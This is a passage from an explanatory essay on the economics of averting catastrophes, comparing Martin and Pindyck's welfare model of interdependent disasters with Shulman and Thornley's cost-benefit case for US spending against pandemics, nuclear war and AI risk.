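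The choice of set matters less than the table suggests. With η at 2, averting all seven instead of the best five is as bad as losing about 1% of consumption forever, while averting none is as bad as losing 22%. A government that ignored the interdependence and paid for everything that passed the ordinary test would make a much smaller mistake than one that did nothing.

The result also depends on treating each programme as a tax on the level of consumption. If both the costs and the benefits instead changed how fast consumption grows, the ordinary test would work for each catastrophe separately. Martin and Pindyck accept this but consider it much less reasonable to model costs that way. Their judgement seems right for a programme such as inspecting shipping containers, which uses a similar share of resources each year.

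### When the loss is total

None of these seven catastrophes is existential as modelled, and Martin and Pindyck set aside nuclear war and asteroids. Their method is hard to extend to existential risks because it measures harm as lost consumption. Suppose each catastrophe in the two-period example destroyed 90% of consumption instead of half. Society would give up 89% of its consumption to avert one of them. If each destroyed 99%, it would give up 99%. As the loss approaches 100%, so does the share society would give up, because utility, −1/C, falls without limit as C approaches zero. Even a tiny chance of losing all consumption would be infinitely bad, so the full model works only if nearly total losses are rare enough to keep expected utility finite.

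The advice to avert only one catastrophe also fails when losses are severe. If averting each one costs 35% of consumption, the advice holds only when each would destroy between about 45% and 52% of consumption. Society should avert neither if the losses are smaller than that, and both if they are larger, because either catastrophe alone would then do too much damage.

Now suppose that society puts a very large but finite value on surviving. If the risks are independent and small, removing one only slightly raises the value of removing another, because the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. The part of the argument that relied on background risk then no longer applies. But each payment still leaves people poorer, so the next one does more harm. With η at 2, a second tax of 35% on what is left does 1.54 times as much harm as the first, while a second tax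 of 0.2% does 1.002 times as much. Paying for one existential risk programme therefore weakens the case for another only if the programmes take a substantial share of what a society consumes.

### Counting deaths

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) uses the value of a statistical life to put a finite price on death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Most studies find values between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck mostly use 7.

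With η at 2, a death then counts as much as losing 87.5% of one's consumption, which lowers utility from −1 to −8. If a pandemic kills 5% of people, average utility is −(0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8) = −1.35. Cutting everyone's consumption by 26% would do the same harm. The Spanish flu of 1918–19 killed roughly 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption. A model that counted only lost consumption would therefore have left out nearly all the damage.

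On this basis, society would give up more than 10% of its consumption to prevent major pandemics. Much of that figure comes from background risk, here the threat of economic collapses. The threat of pandemics likewise makes preventing economic collapses more valuable, but society would still pay less to prevent both than the sum of what it would pay to prevent each alone.

Deaths do change the rule for choosing which catastrophes to avert. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), an earlier draft, points out that the formula that adds benefits and multiplies costs no longer holds, because a deadly catastrophe divides people into two groups that the model treats as having different levels of consumption. A government then has to calculate total welfare for every possible combination of projects.

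The draft does this for a deadly virus and nuclear terrorism, assuming that averting each would cost 5% of consumption. With η at 4, society would give up 10.2% to avert the virus alone or 6.3% to avert nuclear terrorism alone, both more than the cost. But once the virus is no longer a threat, averting nuclear terrorism is worth only 5.01%, which barely covers its cost. The answer also depends on the value of life. If a statistical life is worth only 3 times lifetime consumption, averting the virus is worth 4.9%, less than its cost, and society should pay to avert only nuclear terrorism.

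This method works for catastrophes that kill a few percent of people, but it doesn't put a price on extinction. People's choices about small risks reveal little about what they would pay to avoid certain death, and Martin and Pindyck note that applying the value of a statistical life to a whole country can give a total larger than the country's likely income over the next 40 years. Many people say extinction is worse than other disasters mainly because it would prevent future people from existing, and Martin and Pindyck take no position on how much that matters.

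### Why a donor can ignore the effect and a government may not

A donor who gives $10,000 to prevent war doesn't make society noticeably poorer or the future noticeably safer. Marginal utility and background risk stay about the same, so the donor can evaluate each project separately. The donor may become poorer, which is a reason to stop giving at some point, but it doesn't affect which risk should get the money.

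Even the $100 million in the running example is under a thousandth of a percent of what Americans consume in a year, so a government has little reason to choose between the war (risk A) and the pandemic (risk B). If either catastrophe would kill everyone, and preventing each expected American death is worth $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, then taking 1.0 point off A is worth about $23 trillion and taking 0.8 points off B about $18 trillion. If each costs $100 million, the government should buy both. Unlike a funder with a fixed budget, which has to work out which reduction is better, a government that can raise more money only has to check that each is worth its cost.

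Real reductions are probably much more expensive. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of US programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the programmes to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

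These assumptions are meant to be cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more likely, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The estimates of how much risk the programmes would remove are the weakest part of the argument, because they rest on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours.

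They evaluate their package in isolation, which Martin and Pindyck warn against, but here that makes almost no difference. Americans consume about $20 trillion a year, so $40 billion a year is 0.2% of the total. With η at 2, paying it makes each further dollar of tax hurt about 0.4% more, which is too little to make the cost exceed a benefit 1.6 times as large, let alone 20 times.

The effect would become important if a government tried to remove most of the risk. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85%. At $400 billion for each tenth of a percentage point, removing all of that risk would cost nearly 4% of consumption, and diminishing returns would make the cost much higher. Such a government would have to consider its programmes together.

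Shulman and Thornley argue against reducing risk so much that society becomes poorer. They think a government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to raise taxes sharply and cut spending on things like pensions and medical care, and that voters would reject this. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, partly because the best programmes already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and partly because each programme leaves less risk for others to remove. If safer research and better monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, the first to be introduced would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. This supports the claim that returns diminish, but doesn't establish how quickly, and someone who values the far future highly enough could still want to pay for the second programme.

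Willingness to pay can also include what people would give for the sake of others. Shulman and Thornley argue that if Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which do little for people alive today.

A government that follows cost-benefit analysis will also trade off risks at different rates from a donor who cares only about existential catastrophes. Ord put the chance this century of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, and of an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war at 0.1%. On those figures, cutting the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point directly cuts existential risk by only about 0.02 points, though it may cut it further by leaving the world better able to handle other dangers. A government trying to save its citizens' lives values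 the whole one-point reduction, so it has reason to spend more on preventing nuclear war, relative to AI and pandemics, than the donor would.
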